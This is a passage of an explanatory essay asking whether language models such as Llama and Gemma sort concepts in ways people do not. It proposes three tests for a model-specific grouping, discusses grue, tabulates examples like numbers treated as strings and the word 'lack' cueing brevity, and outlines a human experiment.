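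People also use groupings that they can't state. English speakers end "cats" with an s sound and "dogs" with a z sound, and they do the same with plurals of invented words. This requires sorting consonants by whether the vocal cords vibrate, which most speakers couldn't tell you. Anthropic compares Claude's fluent Spanish to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. So people and a model may share a grouping even if one or both can't describe it. To find out, we have to compare how they treat new cases.

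A grouping should meet three conditions before we call it model-specific. It should predict the model's behaviour in cases not used to find it, and ideally the behaviour should change when researchers alter the grouping inside the model. It should recur with other prompts and tasks, because a single odd wording can produce an odd answer for many reasons. And people should still not group things that way after seeing an explanation and examples.

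The last condition needs care because of grue. Anyone can learn the definition in a minute and then sort emeralds by it correctly, but people still expect the next emerald to be green, not grue. So people can understand a grouping without sharing it. They share it if they would follow it in extending a word or a prediction when the examples leave the choice open.

| Grouping | Predicts new behaviour | Recurs with other prompts or tasks | People don't share it after explanation |
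|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as strings | Yes, mainly in the Llama models | Yes | No, people use it for codes and phone numbers |
| Years around a reference point | Tested only on ratings | Yes, in ratings and internal activity | Untested, but they probably share its general shape |
| "Lack" as a word for brevity | Yes | It works on many questions and in a second model | Untested |

The rarely seen tokens may come closest to meeting all three conditions, since it's hard to imagine an explanation that would lead people to group those strings together. But models grouped them because they rarely appeared in training, and training on enough ordinary text containing them should remove the grouping.

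"Lack" would be easy to test on people. Researchers could ask one group to write "a lack answer" to everyday questions, and other groups to write "a record answer" or just an answer. If the "lack" answers were much shorter than the others, the word would not be a machine-only synonym. If they were about as long as the others, the researchers could show people some of Gemma's answers, explain the connection, and see whether they then understood an unfamiliar phrase like "a lack letter" the way the model treats it.
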